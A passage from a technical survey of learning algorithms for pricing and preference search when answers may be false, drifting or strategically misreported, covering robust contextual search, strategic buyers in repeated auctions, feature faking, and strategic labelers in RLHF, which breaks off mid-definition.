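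To model cases like the child, researchers assume an opponent can falsify up to $C$ answers of its choice. The opponent could represent a buyer who lies for gain, but the theory doesn't depend on why an answer is false.

### Searching for a number when some answers are lies

The oldest version is a game that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed in the 1970s. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to $n$, and a second player asks questions of the form "is it at most $a$?". The first player may lie up to $C$ times. With a million numbers and no lies, bisection takes 20 questions. If one lie is allowed, the second player can ask each question twice, and a third time when the answers disagree. This takes at most 41 questions.

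A counting argument shows how much better a searcher could do. With $q$ questions and at most one lie, each number can produce $q + 1$ different series of answers: the honest one, and one for each place where the lie could fall. No series may fit two numbers, and there are only $2^q$ series, so

$$n(q+1) \le 2^q.$$

For a million numbers, $q$ must be at least 25. In 1980 Ronald Rivest and colleagues found a method that needs about $\log_2 n + C \log_2 \log_2 n + O(C \log C)$ questions. It keeps track of every possible timing of the lies, and each question roughly halves the possibilities. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the method more closely and shows that it needs only $O(C + \log n)$ questions, so each lie adds only a constant number.

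A seller can't avoid a cost of this kind. Suppose a trip is worth 333 dollars to one traveller and 667 to another, and the opponent makes the second traveller answer as the first would for $C$ rounds. A seller that doesn't randomise sees the same answers from both, so it posts the same prices to both. In each round, a price of 333 dollars or less loses at least 333 dollars on the second traveller, and a higher price loses a 333 dollar sale with the first. The seller therefore loses at least $167C$ dollars on one of the two travellers.

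### Waiting until a cut is safe

*Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithm that tolerates arbitrary false answers with many features. If the learner knows that at most $c$ answers are false, then the true vector contradicts at most $c$ answers, so the learner keeps every vector that contradicts $c$ or fewer. It discards the vectors on one side of a line, or of a plane when there are more features, only if all the vectors it must keep are on the other side.

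Take the disc of possible weights and $c = 1$, so that at most one answer is false. The traveller refuses a trip that only saves time, at no extra cost, and then one that only adds comfort. Only vectors with two positive weights contradict both answers, and they fill a quarter of the disc. Cutting along either of the lines that the learner asked about would remove protected vectors, so neither cut is safe. A cut along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is safe, although no question was about that line. It removes the thin cap beyond the line, which is 9% of the disc.

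Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that after order $d^2c$ questions, some safe cut of this kind removes enough volume, and they use the Perceptron to help find it. Their algorithm is a version of Projected Volume that makes one safe cut where the original would ask one question, which raises the total to order $d^3c$ questions, times logarithmic factors.

If the number of false answers, $C$, is unknown, the learner runs several copies of the algorithm, some of which learn from only a small random share of the answers. A copy that uses one answer in $C$ receives about one false answer on average. The regret is $O(C d^3\, \mathrm{polylog}\, T)$, where "polylog" means some power of the logarithm. With ten features, a hundred false answers and a million rounds, $Cd^3 \log^2 T$ is about 19 million. Regret is at most 1 per round, so it can't exceed one million in total, and the bound guarantees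 nothing in this example.

### Lowering weights instead of deleting vectors

Two years later, Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, stopped cutting altogether and gave each vector a weight, as Liu and colleagues had done for random errors. A total weight of 1 starts out spread evenly over all possible vectors. In each round, the learner does the following:

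1. It finds the threshold $p$ that has equal weight on the vectors giving the item a value of at least $p + \varepsilon/2$ and on those giving it at most $p - \varepsilon/2$.
2. It posts $p$.
3. It multiplies the weights on the side that the answer supports by 3/2 and those on the other side by 1/2. Vectors in the band between the two sides keep their weight.

The two sides start out equal, so the total stays at 1. After the traveller's mistaken no to the first trip, the half of the disc containing the true weights drops from 50% of the total weight to 25%. If the same trip comes up again, two honest yeses raise that share to 37.5% and then 56%, and the assistant goes back to asking for a positive amount.

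The proof follows $\Phi$, the total weight of the vectors within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\theta$. A false answer can at most halve it. A true answer never lowers it, because the band protects these vectors when the threshold passes close to $\theta$. If the threshold is off by more than $\varepsilon$, a true answer multiplies $\Phi$ by 3/2. Since $\Phi$ starts at about $(\varepsilon/2)^d$ and can't exceed 1, the number $N$ of misjudgements with true answers satisfies

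$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^d \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^C \left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^N \le 1.$$

The total is therefore $O(C + d \log(1/\varepsilon))$, and the learner does not need $C$ as an input. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is about 90 misjudgements, plus fewer than three for each false answer. The bound proved for Projected Volume is about 1,500, even when every answer is true.

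The main drawback is that the running time grows like $T^d$. For the absolute loss, Paes Leme and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm whose total loss is $O(C_1 + d\log T)$, where $C_1$ is the sum over rounds of how much the value differs from $\theta \cdot x_t$. If the traveller's mood shifts the value of a thousand trips by one dollar each, all thousand rounds count towards $C$, but $C_1$ is only 1.

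These guarantees are weak when random errors are frequent. At an error rate of 10%, a million rounds contain about 100,000 false answers, and the bound allows about 270,000 misjudgements. By contrast, when each answer is flipped independently, the best guarantee keeps the total absolute loss fixed however long the game lasts.

### Why false answers cost a seller more

A learner that keeps setting prices near the median ends up alternating between prices just above and just below the true value. This is harmless under the ε-ball loss, but a seller loses a whole sale each time the price is even a dollar too high. The weights hardly change after each lost sale, so the losses continue.

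Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Contextual Pricing*, avoid this by running $C + 1$ copies of the best algorithm for honest buyers and posting the highest price that any copy suggests. If the buyer refuses, only the copy that suggested the price learns from the answer, and a copy with too many refusals drops out. If the buyer accepts, one randomly chosen copy learns from the answer. Because each answer reaches only one copy, at least one copy never receives a false answer. When the highest price sells, the seller loses no more than it would have lost at that copy's price. The total regret is about $C + 1$ times the regret with honest buyers, or $O(Cd \log\log T)$ when $T$ is large.

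Gupta and colleagues prove that, even with one feature, no deterministic algorithm can achieve a bound of $O(C + d\log\log T)$, in which $C$ is added rather than multiplied. Cautious search loses little revenue because a single refusal rules out nearly the whole interval. If that refusal may be false, the seller has to check it, and each check risks another sale.

A seller who accepts $\log T$ in place of $\log\log T$ can keep the loss from false answers separate from the loss from searching. Kalupahana and colleagues do this for one feature with bisection. Before offering each midpoint as a price, the seller tests both ends of the current interval. If the buyer refuses the lower end or accepts the upper one, the seller goes back to the previous, larger interval. A step with truthful answers brings the search one interval closer to the right place, and a false answer sets it back by at most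 one, so the regret is $O(C + \log T)$ when the seller knows $C$.

When there are many features, *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* combines the weights with stored examples. Suppose the seller earlier priced a trip that only saves time at 600 dollars and one that only adds comfort at 300, and both prices were nearly exact. Then the trip $(0.8, 0.6)$ must be worth about $0.8 \times 600 + 0.6 \times 300 = 660$ dollars. Some stored prices are wrong, so the seller keeps $2M + 1$ separate sets of examples, where $M$ is an upper limit on the number of wrong prices.

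- If every set can predict the current item, the seller ranks the lowest values that the sets allow and posts the $(M+1)$-th highest. At most $M$ sets contain a wrong example, so this price is never above the true value, and it is at most $1/(4T)$ below it.
- Otherwise the seller posts the median, updates the weights, and stores the item and price in a set that could not predict the item.

The weights limit how often the median is far from the true value, so $M$ only has to be of order $C + d\log T$. Each set fills up after order $d$ examples, because every new one must add a direction that the set was missing. Multiplying the two gives

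$$O(Cd + d^2 \log T).$$

If the buyer also revealed whether each price was nearly exact, the second term would fall to $d \log T$. But the proof defines "nearly exact" as within $1/T^3$, a margin far too small for anyone to judge.

A seller who doesn't know $C$ can't choose $M$, so it keeps a single set and discards it whenever an answer contradicts the prediction. False refusals may have made the prediction too low, and a buyer who accepts a low price doesn't reveal the error. The seller must therefore occasionally ask for slightly more, which loses the sale if the prediction was right. These checks add $O(d \log^2 T)$ to the regret. Some such addition is unavoidable, because even with one feature, no algorithm that doesn't know $C$ can guarantee regret of $O(C)$ plus a term of lower order than $\log^2 T$ with probability $1 - 1/T$.

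Finding the median still takes time of order $T^d$. With ten features and a thousand rounds, that is $10^{30}$ steps.

### Several kinds of people behind the answers

*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* assumes that each answer comes from one of $K$ types of buyer, each with its own θ. Each buyer's type is random, with fixed probabilities that the seller doesn't know. Contexts may still come in any order.

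Suppose three equally common types of traveller use the same assistant, and it can't tell them apart. The table gives the value of three trips in dollars.

| | Weights | Time only, (1, 0) | Comfort only, (0, 1) | Both, (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (0.9, 0) | 900 | 0 | 630 |
| Comfort-loving | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 900 | 630 |
| Moderate | (0.3, 0.3) | 300 | 300 | 420 |
| Median | none | 300 | 300 | 630 |
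| Average | (0.4, 0.4) | 400 | 400 | 560 |

A learner that raises its asking price after a yes and lowers it after a no tends towards the median. The medians for the first two trips imply weights of (0.3, 0.3), which would make the third trip worth 420 dollars. The third trip's median is 630 dollars, so no single set of weights θ fits all three.

None of the travellers has the average values, although the average does correspond to a θ that linear regression on randomly chosen asks would find. An assistant that spent 400 dollars of each traveller's money to save ten hours would be acting against the wishes of two travellers in three. A seller who charged 400 dollars would also do badly, because only the hurried travellers would buy and revenue would average 133 dollars per traveller, compared with 300 at a price of 900.

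If one type is much more common than the others, a learner built to withstand false answers will tend to find that type's θ. It treats the minority's honest answers as errors, so its estimate leaves out the minority's values.

The algorithm for this problem, optimistic posterior sampling, doesn't look for a single θ. It gives a weight to each candidate population, meaning a list of types and how common they are. In each round it draws a population at random according to the weights and posts the price that would earn most from it. It then multiplies each population's weight by $e^{-\ell}$, where

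$$\ell = (\text{answer} - \text{predicted chance of a yes})^2 - \lambda \cdot (\text{best possible revenue}),$$

with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0. The second term, scaled by a small number $\lambda$, favours populations that would pay well. Without it, the seller might settle on a low price that everyone accepts and never find out about the hurried travellers.

The regret is $O(K\sqrt{dT})$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the seller doesn't need to know $K$. Regret is measured against a seller who knows the whole population but not which type will arrive next. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{KdT}$ once $T$ is large enough. The running time is exponential in $K$ and $d$.

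If the seller finds out after each round which type answered, it can run a separate copy of Projected Volume for each type. The regret bound stays the same, but the algorithm then runs in polynomial time. An assistant that knows who is signed in has an even easier problem, because it can run a separate search for each person's θ. The difficulty remains for shared accounts and for ratings that a company pools from many people.

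### Values that drift

An honest answer describes θ at the time of the question. If the traveller accepts a comfortable trip at 260 dollars but later values a step up in comfort at only 230, the old cut excludes the traveller's current values. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam use $V$ for the known limit on the total distance that θ moves.

Suppose there is only one feature, and the seller has settled on a price of 659 dollars for a trip worth 660 to the traveller. If the trip's value falls to 650, the traveller refuses every time until the seller reacts. If it rises to 900, the traveller keeps accepting, and the seller never learns that anything has changed. The seller therefore restarts after any refusal of a price that should have been safe, and also after a fixed number of rounds even if every answer was yes. A restart discards all earlier answers and returns to the full range of possible values.

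The seller also charges a margin $\delta$ below the lowest value it considers possible, which costs about $T\delta$ over the whole game. The value must then fall by more than $\delta$ to cause an unexpected refusal, so at most $V/\delta$ can occur. The costs of the margin and of these refusals are equal when $\delta = \sqrt{V/T}$, and each is then $\sqrt{TV}$. With $V = 1$ and a million rounds, the margin is one dollar and the seller restarts at least every thousand rounds. It restarts at most about 2,000 times and asks ten bisecting questions after each restart, so it spends at most about 2% of the rounds searching.

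With several features, a small drift can cause a much larger error. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam construct an example with two hand-picked prices, in which the seller allows a margin of error of 10 dollars in every cut. The traveller accepts a comfort-only trip at 260 dollars, and the value of comfort then falls by 30 dollars. The traveller next refuses to pay 240 dollars for a trip that is almost the same but saves a few minutes. The two cuts imply that comfort is worth at least 250 dollars and that ten saved hours are worth at most 10 dollars, when those hours are really worth 500. The seller then offers the saved hours for nothing and the traveller accepts, so no refusal ever reveals the mistake.

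To avoid this, the algorithm keeps several versions of the knowledge set, with margins of $\delta$, $2\delta$, $4\delta$ and so on. In the example, a margin of 40 dollars is enough to keep the true weights in the set. That set still allows a wide range of values for saved time, so the seller keeps exploring. Exploring adds at most order $d^2 \log^2 T$ regret after each restart, and there are order $1 + \sqrt{TV/d}$ restarts, so total regret is at most order $(d^2 + d^{3/2}\sqrt{TV}) \log^2 T$. No deterministic algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{TV} + \log\log T$.

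### How the losses grow

The table compares the bounds for a seller with ten features, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants. The figures for three types measure loss against the best price for the group, while the other figures measure it against the buyer's exact value.

| Buyers | Bound | A million rounds | A billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with one fixed θ | $d\log\log T + d\log d$ | 49 | 53 |
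| 100 false answers, number known | $Cd + d^2\log T$ | 2,400 | 3,100 |
| 100 false answers, number unknown | $Cd + d^2\log T + d\log^2 T$ | 4,300 | 7,400 |
| Three types | $K\sqrt{dT}$ | 9,500 | 300,000 |
| Total drift of 1 | $(d^2 + d^{3/2}\sqrt{TV})\log^2 T$ | 6.1 million | 430 million |

The upper bound for drift is uninformative at a million rounds because it is larger than the loss from never selling anything. The true loss may be far smaller, since the lower bound is only about 1,000 for a million rounds and 32,000 for a billion.

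A lasting change should be treated as a change in θ, not as a run of false answers. If θ moves once, halfway through, the move counts only once towards $V$. But up to half of all the answers may be false when measured against the old θ, which would make a bound that grows with $C$ useless.

The table also assumes that $C$ and $V$ stay fixed while $T$ grows, which is doubtful for a person. If someone's values shift at a steady rate, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does $\sqrt{TV}$, so the loss per round never falls to zero. If a traveller's weights move by a total of 0.1 in every hundred trips, the unavoidable loss is on the order of 30 dollars a trip as long as the drift continues.

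## Buyers who refuse in order to lower later prices

The corruption bounds cover an opponent who puts false answers wherever they do the most harm. A buyer who lies to lower later prices is more predictable, because lying usually means giving up a good deal now, so the buyer does it only when later prices make up for the loss.

### What one refusal is worth

Suppose an airline keeps selling the same trip to one traveller, who values it at 600 dollars. The airline knows only that the value is between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and it searches by bisection. An honest traveller accepts the first price, 500 dollars, and gains 100. The airline then closes in on 600 dollars, and the traveller soon gains almost nothing from each trip. If the traveller instead refuses 500 dollars, the airline concludes that the trip is worth less than that and never charges as much again.

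| Trip | Price, honest traveller | Gain | Price after the lie | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 | 750 | 0 | 250 | 350 |
| 3 | 625 | 0 | 375 | 225 |
| 4 | 562.50 | 37.50 | 437.50 | 162.50 |
| 5 | 593.75 | 6.25 | 468.75 | 131.25 |

Over five trips, the lie raises the traveller's gain from 144 dollars to 869 dollars. The lie still adds just over 100 dollars on each later trip, so the airline's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

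Whether the lie pays depends on how much the traveller cares about later trips. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be what a dollar gained in the next round is worth today. In units of 1,000 dollars, and with no last round, honesty is worth

$$0.1 + 0.0375\gamma^3 + 0.00625\gamma^4 + \dots$$

and the lie is worth

$$\sum_{t=2}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(0.1 + 2^{-t}\right) = \frac{0.1\gamma}{1-\gamma} + \frac{0.5\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

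Lying and answering truthfully earn a buyer the same amount when $\gamma \approx 0.24$, so a buyer who values a dollar in the next round at more than 24 cents does better by lying.

More patient travellers should refuse more often. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a traveller who plans to refuse for a while and then accept everything does best by refusing four times, which keeps every later price below 63 dollars. That plan is worth about 3,560 dollars today, compared with 133 dollars for answering honestly.

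### The game between seller and buyer

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, gave the formal model. The seller chooses a pricing algorithm and announces it. The buyer, who values each item at $v$, then picks the answers $a_t$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) that maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} a_t (v - p_t).$$

Given those answers, the seller's strategic regret is $Tv - \sum_t a_t p_t$. This is the same pricing loss as before, summed over all rounds, except that the buyer no longer answers honestly.

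Much of the literature on online learning compares a seller with the best single price in hindsight, and Amin and colleagues explain why that comparison fails here. Suppose the traveller refuses every price above 10 dollars. Given those answers, 10 dollars is the best fixed price, so a seller who charges it has no regret by the usual measure, yet loses 590 dollars a trip. An algorithm that does better by this measure lowers its price to 10 dollars sooner.

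The results depend on the buyer's horizon, $T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$, which is roughly the number of rounds the buyer cares about. In a long game it is close to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$.

### Why a seller cannot profit from a fully patient buyer's answers

If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, every algorithm has regret proportional to $T$. Amin and colleagues prove this by turning the repeated game into a single sale:

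1. The buyer states a value $b$.
2. The seller simulates the whole repeated game between its algorithm and a buyer with value $b$ who plays as well as possible.
3. The seller picks one of the $T$ simulated rounds at random and carries out that round's price and answer for real.

The buyer does best by stating the true value. Stating any other value would make the simulation play a different strategy in the repeated game, and the one it plays for the true value is already the buyer's best. The seller's expected loss in the single sale equals its average loss per round in the repeated game. So if an algorithm could eventually get almost the full value from every possible buyer, a seller could do the same in one sale to a stranger.

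That is impossible, because buyers with low values refuse a high price and the others get a bargain at a low price. Amin and colleagues show that for some value between 0 and 1 the expected loss is at least 1/12, so the regret is at least $T/12$. With discounting, the seller picks earlier rounds with higher probability in step 3, and the bound becomes $T_\gamma/12$.

The lowest worst-case loss a seller can achieve in a single sale is $1/e$, or about 0.37. The seller achieves it by drawing a price $p$ between $1/e$ and 1 at random with density $1/p$. Against a fully patient buyer, no algorithm has a better worst case than drawing a new price from this distribution in every round and ignoring the answers.

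A buyer has no reason to lie if the answers don't affect later prices. Amin and colleagues point out that a seller who posts uniformly random prices would therefore soon have a good estimate of what the buyer is willing to pay. But if the seller starts to base prices on that estimate, a patient buyer can change the answers to cancel out the seller's advantage.

### Lowering the price slowly

A seller can make lying less profitable for an impatient buyer. The first algorithm of Amin and colleagues starts at the highest possible price and multiplies it by $\sqrt{T}/(1+\sqrt{T})$ after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts a price, the seller charges that price for the rest of the game.

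With a million trips, each refusal lowers the price by only 0.1%. A traveller with $\gamma = 0.9$ who values the trip at 600 dollars would refuse until the price reached about 594 dollars, because waiting any longer would cost more than it saved. The airline loses about 6 million of the 600 million dollars it could have earned. In general, the regret is $O(T_\gamma\sqrt{T})$.

*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* proves that no algorithm of this kind can reduce regret below order $\sqrt{T}$, even if the buyer is honest. If the price falls in small steps, it takes many refusals to reach the buyer's value. If it falls in large steps, it can end up well below that value and stay there.

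### Repeating a refused price

The same paper adds a penalty to Kleinberg and Leighton's cautious search by having the seller keep offering a refused price until the buyer has refused it $r$ times. This delays lower prices, which makes them worth less to an impatient buyer.

In the bisection example with $\gamma = 0.5$, lying is worth 267 dollars to the traveller today and answering honestly is worth 105. If the traveller has to refuse 500 dollars three times before the price drops, lying is worth only 67 dollars. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the price drop has to require 26 refusals before answering honestly is the better choice.

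The penalty also applies to honest refusals. When the airline asks 750 dollars for the 600-dollar trip, it now loses $r$ sales instead of one. Cautious search suits this defence because it leads to only about $\log\log T$ refused prices. If the seller knows an upper limit on $\gamma$, it can choose $r$ so that the regret is

$$O(T_\gamma \log T \log\log T).$$

The paper also states a bound of $O(\log\log T)$ for $\gamma \le 1/2$ and $r = 1$ (no repeats). That can't be right, because the formula it relies on then contains a term proportional to $T$. If a trip is worth 510 dollars to the traveller and $\gamma = 1/2$, refusing a price of 500 costs the traveller 10 dollars but lowers the next price to 250. Buying at that price gains the traveller 260 dollars, which is worth 130 today. The seller never charges more than 500 again, so it loses at least 10 dollars on every trip.

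### Leaving room for small lies

Repeats alone can't prevent every lie. A buyer whose value is only slightly above the price loses almost nothing by refusing, and may still gain from lower prices later. But the seller can work out how far above a refused price the buyer's value could be.

Let $q$ be the last price the buyer accepted, and suppose the seller never charges less than $q$ again. A buyer who lies about a price $p$ gives up $v - p$ now. The benefits start $r$ rounds later and are at most $v - q$ per round, so today they are worth at most $(v-q)\gamma^r/(1-\gamma)$. If $r$ is large enough that $\gamma^r < 1 - \gamma$, the lie can pay only if

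$$v - p < \frac{\gamma^r}{1 - \gamma - \gamma^r}\,(p - q).$$

With $\gamma = 0.75$ and eight refusals, the fraction is about 0.67. If the traveller accepted 500 dollars and then refused 520 eight times, the trip is worth less than about 533 dollars to them. The airline should therefore keep values between 520 and 533 dollars in its search.

*Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017) gives an algorithm of this kind, called PRRFES. After the repeated refusals, the seller returns to the last accepted price for many rounds. The seller then raises the price again in smaller steps, going past the refused price if the buyer keeps accepting. The strategic regret is $O(\log\log T)$ for a fixed $\gamma$, the same order as with honest buyers, and the seller doesn't need to know $T$.

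Being able to go back above a refused price matters when the seller doesn't know $T$. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) proves that many algorithms that can't do this have regret proportional to $T$, because a few early lies hold the price down permanently. It also gives a version for $\gamma$ above about 0.62 that never lowers its price, so a refusal can only delay the next increase. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2020) extends the $O(\log\log T)$ bound to auctions with several bidders.

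The table lists the proven upper limits on the seller's losses over a million trips worth 600 dollars each, with $\gamma = 0.95$. A seller who knew the value could earn 600 million dollars.

| Algorithm | Strategic regret | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slow price cuts (Amin and colleagues) | $O(T_\gamma\sqrt{T})$ | 49 million dollars |
| Cautious search with repeats | $O(T_\gamma \log T \log\log T)$ | 2 million dollars |
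| PRRFES | $O(\log\log T)$ for fixed $\gamma$ | 0.3 million dollars |

These guarantees are much weaker for buyers with ordinary patience. A traveller who flies every week and discounts money at 5% a year has a $\gamma$ of about 0.999. At that $\gamma$, the rule used for PRRFES in the table would require about 7,700 refusals of the same price, or almost 150 years of weekly flights.

Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient because an ad is worth most just after someone has looked at the product. But $\gamma$ measures impatience per round, and an advertiser may take part in thousands of auctions a day. Even an advertiser who values tomorrow only half as much as today has a $\gamma$ of 0.9993 if it takes part in a thousand auctions a day.

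### Learning first and pricing later

Sellers can also delay the effect of every answer. Amin and colleagues' second algorithm from 2013 does this for a buyer whose value varies randomly from round to round. The game consists of phases of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In each phase, the seller first tries every price on a short list many times, then charges the one that earned most. To bring the price down, the buyer has to keep refusing good deals throughout the test period before getting any benefit.

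Longer tests make buyers lose more by lying, but they also reduce the seller's revenue. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets this balance, and the regret is of order $T^\alpha + T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors. With a million rounds ($T$) and a horizon ($T_\gamma$) of 1,000, the best choice is $\alpha \approx 0.71$, which gives a regret of about 17,500, ignoring constants, compared with a lower bound of order 1,000.

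Amin and colleagues (2014) extend the idea to items with different features, assuming that contexts are random and vary in every direction. The seller posts uniformly random prices for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, estimates $\theta$ from the answers, and sets prices from that estimate for the rest of the game. In those later rounds, the answers no longer affect prices, so the buyer has no reason to lie.

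During the learning phase, most lies cost the buyer more than they bring in. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the buyer lies 100 rounds before the phase ends, the gains after the phase are worth at most 10,000 dollars when it ends, or 27 cents when discounted to the time of the lie. The lie therefore pays only if the random price is within 27 cents of the true value.

With a million rounds, the proof limits the buyer to about 180 lies among 10,000 answers, with 99% probability. The seller then subtracts a margin from every price to cover both these lies and ordinary sampling error. The regret is

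$$O\!\left(T^{2/3}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{\log(1/\gamma)}}\right).$$

The constants are so large that, even with two features, the bound is higher than the total value of all the items until there are about two billion rounds.

*Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) reduces the dependence on $T$ to logarithms with a policy called CORP. The paper studies second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or a reserve price, whichever is higher. Each bidder has their own $\theta$, and the seller knows the distribution of the noise in the bidders' valuations.

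CORP divides the game into episodes that double in length. It updates its estimates only at the start of each episode, using the outcomes of the previous episode's auctions and ignoring the amounts bid. If a bidder who values an ad at 600 dollars bids 550 and still wins, the false bid has no effect on the estimate. To influence later prices, the bidder has to lose an auction they wanted to win, or win one at a price they didn't want to pay.

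For a fixed number of bidders and a fixed $\gamma$, the regret is $O(d \log(Td) \log T)$. With $N$ bidders, the bound is $N$ times as large, and strategic behaviour adds a further term of order

$$Nd\left(\frac{\log T}{\log(1/\gamma)}\right)^2.$$

With ten features, a million rounds and $\gamma = 0.9$, this extra term is about 77 times as large as the rest of the bound, ignoring constants.

If the seller doesn't know the noise distribution, the regret bounds that Golrezaei and colleagues prove for their other policies grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise* (Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2019) makes almost no assumption about the shape of the noise and presents a policy designed to limit the number of rounds in which bidders lie significantly. The seller can then handle the small number of false answers like any other corruption.

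### Learning from other buyers

A seller with many buyers can remove the incentive to lie, even if the buyers are perfectly patient, by basing each buyer's price only on other buyers' answers. Buyers then can't lower their own prices by refusing. Amin and colleagues noted in 2013 that this condition holds automatically when a new buyer arrives in every round.

Golrezaei and colleagues describe an auction by Yash Kanoria and Hamid Nazerzadeh that uses this idea with returning bidders. It sets each bidder's reserve price from the other bidders' bids, and its revenue can come as close as the seller likes to that of the best fixed auction. But it assumes that everyone's values come from the same distribution. The method can estimate what similar buyers tend to value, but not how a particular buyer differs from them.

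Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, allow the seller to learn from the same buyers it charges, but only rarely. Their buyers submit sealed bids instead of yes or no answers. The seller runs an ordinary learning algorithm and adds two secret random choices:

- With a very small probability $\rho$, it uses the current bid for learning. Otherwise it discards the bid after the sale.
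- With probability $\varepsilon$, it ignores what it has learned and posts a uniformly random price.

A false bid can affect later prices only if the seller uses it for learning, so its expected benefit is at most $2\rho\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If the bid is off by $\Delta$, a random price falls between the bid and the true value with probability $\Delta$, and the buyer then loses $\Delta/2$ on average. The random prices thus give a false bid an expected cost of about $\varepsilon\Delta^2/2$. Huh and Kandasamy choose $\rho$ small enough that only bids within $\varepsilon/4$ of the true value make sense.

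This result holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no buyer could gain by changing only their own. A game with several buyers can have many equilibria, some much worse for the seller than others. Strategy-robust regret is the seller's loss in the worst one, compared with the best fixed linear pricing rule for the true values. If $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the buyers' discount factors, this regret is

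$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}\right)\sqrt{T\log(T/\varepsilon)} + \varepsilon T\right).$$

The term $\varepsilon T$ means that the seller may keep losing a fixed amount per round. Huh and Kandasamy prove that removing this loss is computationally hard even if every bid is honest, because the values in their model can follow any pattern and don't have to be linear in the features.

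This protection makes learning extremely slow. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the seller learns from about one bid in 18 million under the formula for $\rho$, so a seller with a million sales would most likely learn nothing.

### False features instead of false answers

So far the seller has seen the true context, but sellers often set prices using information that buyers can change. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that Home Depot charged Android users more, which a customer could avoid by making the browser report a different device. Loan applicants may likewise misstate their income. In both cases the false information changes the price but not the buyer's value, which still depends on the true context.

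Faking a feature lowers the price immediately, so even a buyer who cares only about the current round has a reason to do it. Repeating refused prices doesn't prevent this, but the cost of faking limits it. Liu, Yang and colleagues model that cost as growing with the square of the change in the feature.

Suppose reporting a feature one unit lower reduces the price by 200 dollars, and faking a reduction of $z$ units costs the buyer $200z^2$ dollars. The buyer's net saving is $200z - 200z^2$ dollars, which is highest at $z = 0.5$. Every buyer therefore reports the feature half a unit too low, and a seller who knows the cost of faking can add half a unit back before setting the price.

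To make that correction, the seller needs to know how features affect value, and it can't learn this from false features. Liu, Yang and colleagues therefore start with uniformly random prices. Faking a feature in these rounds takes effort and can't lower the price, so buyers report the truth. The seller estimates $\theta$ from these rounds and uses it to correct for faking in later ones.

The regret is $O(\sqrt{T})$, and no policy can achieve a lower order in this model. A seller who assumes the reported features are true has regret proportional to $T$. A seller who doesn't know what faking costs can estimate it from a small number of returning customers by comparing the features they report when prices are random with those they report later.

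## People who misreport to steer an AI system

Every dollar off a price is a gain for the buyer and a loss for the seller. An assistant that serves only its user has no such conflict with them. Suppose it asks permission to book the trip, which is worth 660 dollars to the traveller, at a fare of 500 dollars. A traveller who lies and refuses loses 160 dollars of value now, and the assistant will then skip similar trips that the traveller would have liked. Refusing doesn't lower the fare, so no later gain offsets these losses.

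People again have a reason to lie when their answers also affect someone else's interests. If the assistant's provider sets its fee by what the user seems willing to pay, the user gains by appearing to value trips less. If an employer gives a few upgrades to the staff who value them most, people gain by appearing to value them more. And if a company trains one model on many people's answers, each person can gain by exaggerating, because that shifts the model towards their own tastes.

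Even without a conflict, people may adapt their answers to a crude learner. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that it learned from listening time, though the algorithm was the same for both groups. This shows that people change how much feedback they give, but not that they give false feedback. The evidence for false feedback comes from a survey after the experiment, in which nearly half the participants said they tried to influence their recommendations in daily life. Some said they ignored songs they liked so that the service wouldn't play too many similar ones.

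### Two travellers who share an assistant

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called labelers compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labelers try to steer the result.

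In their model, each of $k$ labelers has a hidden value vector $\theta_i$ and compares $n$ pairs of options. The more strongly a labeler prefers an option, the more likely they are to choose it. A strategic labeler answers as if they had some other vector. From all the answers $D$, the algorithm picks a policy $\pi(D)$, meaning a rule for how the AI system behaves, and tries to maximise the labelers' average value. Write $J_i$ for the value that labeler $i$ gets from a policy, and $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's answers. The algorithm is strategyproof if

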